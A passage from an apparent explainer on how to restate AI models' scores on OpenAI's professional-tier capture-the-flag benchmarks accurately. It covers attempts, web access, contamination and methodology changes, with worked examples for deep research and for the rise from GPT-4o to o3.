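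Omitting that a model had internet access can also change what its score means. Deep research solved 70% of OpenAI's professional-tier challenges only when it could search for the solutions. Without that detail, "solved 70%" suggests that the model can beat most hard challenges on its own.

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk on references that come from AI companies, or from preprints with at least half their authors at an AI company, so readers can see at a glance which evidence is self-reported. A second symbol could similarly mark scores on challenges with public solutions. It would take up no more room than the asterisk and would stay attached to the number when someone copied it.

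### A procedure for restating a score

Anyone who wants to repeat a score can avoid most of these problems with six steps:

1. Open the developer's own document and check its date, since a later version may give a different score for the same model.
2. Name the exact model, and say whose difficulty label you are using. "OpenAI's professional tier" is clearer than "professional-level challenges".
3. Give the number of attempts. "Solved at least once in 12 attempts" is accurate where "solves" is not.
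4. State whether the model could search the web.
5. Report what the developer disclosed about contamination. If it disclosed nothing, write that.
6. Before comparing two scores, check that the challenges and the method stayed the same. If they did not, name the change in the same sentence.

When there is no room for the conditions, dropping the percentage is usually better. "OpenAI's models have improved considerably at CTF challenges" is vague, but readers won't mistake it for a measurement.

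### Restating deep research's professional score

Deep research is a useful test of the procedure because OpenAI published several figures for the same tier. The released model's pass@12 was 70% with browsing and 47% without. Removing the rollouts in which it had found solutions or hints lowered its pass@1 with browsing from 29.6% to 17.7%. Someone in a hurry could combine these figures in several wrong ways:

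| Draft | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Deep research solves 70% of professional hacking challenges." | It sounds like unaided work in a single attempt. |
| "Without contamination, its score falls from 70% to 58%." | It subtracts a 12-point fall in pass@1 from a pass@12 score. |
| "Without contamination, its score falls from 70% to 42%." | It applies the 40% relative fall in pass@1 to pass@12. |
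| "Without contamination, its score falls from 70% to 17.7%." | It compares 12 attempts with one. |
| "Its uncontaminated score is 47%." | Working offline prevents lookups, but the model may still remember solutions. |

A fall in pass@1 does not determine the fall in pass@12, so the 42% is close to the offline score of 47% only by coincidence. That closeness makes the 42% especially tempting to use.

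A restatement that follows the six steps could read:

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that deep research, without web access, solved 47% of the company's professional-tier CTF challenges at least once in 12 attempts. The challenges were public, so its training data may have included some solutions.

With room for another two sentences, the writer could add:

With web access, the figure was 70%, but the model found solutions or hints online in many attempts. Removing those attempts lowered its single-attempt success rate with web access from 29.6% to 17.7%.

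The longer version reports each pair of figures under its own measure and doesn't attribute the whole 23-point difference to contamination. For a chart label, "47% (public challenges, offline, 12 attempts)" is enough.

The offline score is the right one for describing skill or progress. But a writer explaining why OpenAI rated the model below High should mention the 70% score, because quoting only 47% would make the margin below the threshold look larger than the one OpenAI relied on.

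### Restating the rise from 1% to 59%

The other example is a line on a chart that starts with GPT-4o's 1% on the professional tier and ends with o3's 59% about a year later. Both numbers are correct, but these are the published scores that the line would pass through or skip:

| Model | Card | Professional tier | Attempts | Difference from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1% | 10 | |
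| o1-preview | September 2024 | 7.3% | 12 | Up to 60 rounds of tool use instead of 30 |
| o1-preview | December 2024 | 16% | 12 | Updated methodology |
| o1 | December 2024 | 13% | 12 | |
| Deep research, browsing | February 2025 | 70% | 12 | Web access, slightly different challenge set |
| Deep research, no browsing | February 2025 | 47% | 12 | Slightly different challenge set |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 12, from 16 rollouts | No web access |

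If a chart included both of o1-preview's scores, the 9-point difference would look like progress, although the model was the same. The choice of deep research score matters even more, because OpenAI's models appear to get worse in April 2025 if the chart uses 70% but better if it uses 47%.

The line also predicts later scores poorly. It rises by about five percentage points a month, so it would have reached nearly 80% by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 27%, but probably on the harder challenge set from July, so the apparent drop is not evidence about its skill.

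Writing "a 59-fold increase" would be worse than the line, because if GPT-4o's 1% was a single challenge, a second lucky success would have halved the increase.

Still, it would be wrong to dismiss the rise altogether. Even if o3 had remembered the solutions to half the challenges it solved, and could not have solved them otherwise, it would have scored about 30%, which is far above GPT-4o's 1%. Two extra attempts per challenge can't explain a difference of that size either. A fair restatement keeps the improvement and drops the slope:

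In 2024, GPT-4o solved 1% of OpenAI's professional-tier CTF challenges at least once in 10 attempts. In April 2025, o3, without web access, solved 59% at least once in 12 attempts. OpenAI changed its test methods between the two tests and did not report checking whether either model had memorized solutions.

A chart should show the scores as separate points and break the line at December 2024, when OpenAI reported its new methodology, and at July 2025, when it replaced the challenges. A line can connect the scores of two models that OpenAI ran on the same set, as it did with o3 and ChatGPT agent in July.
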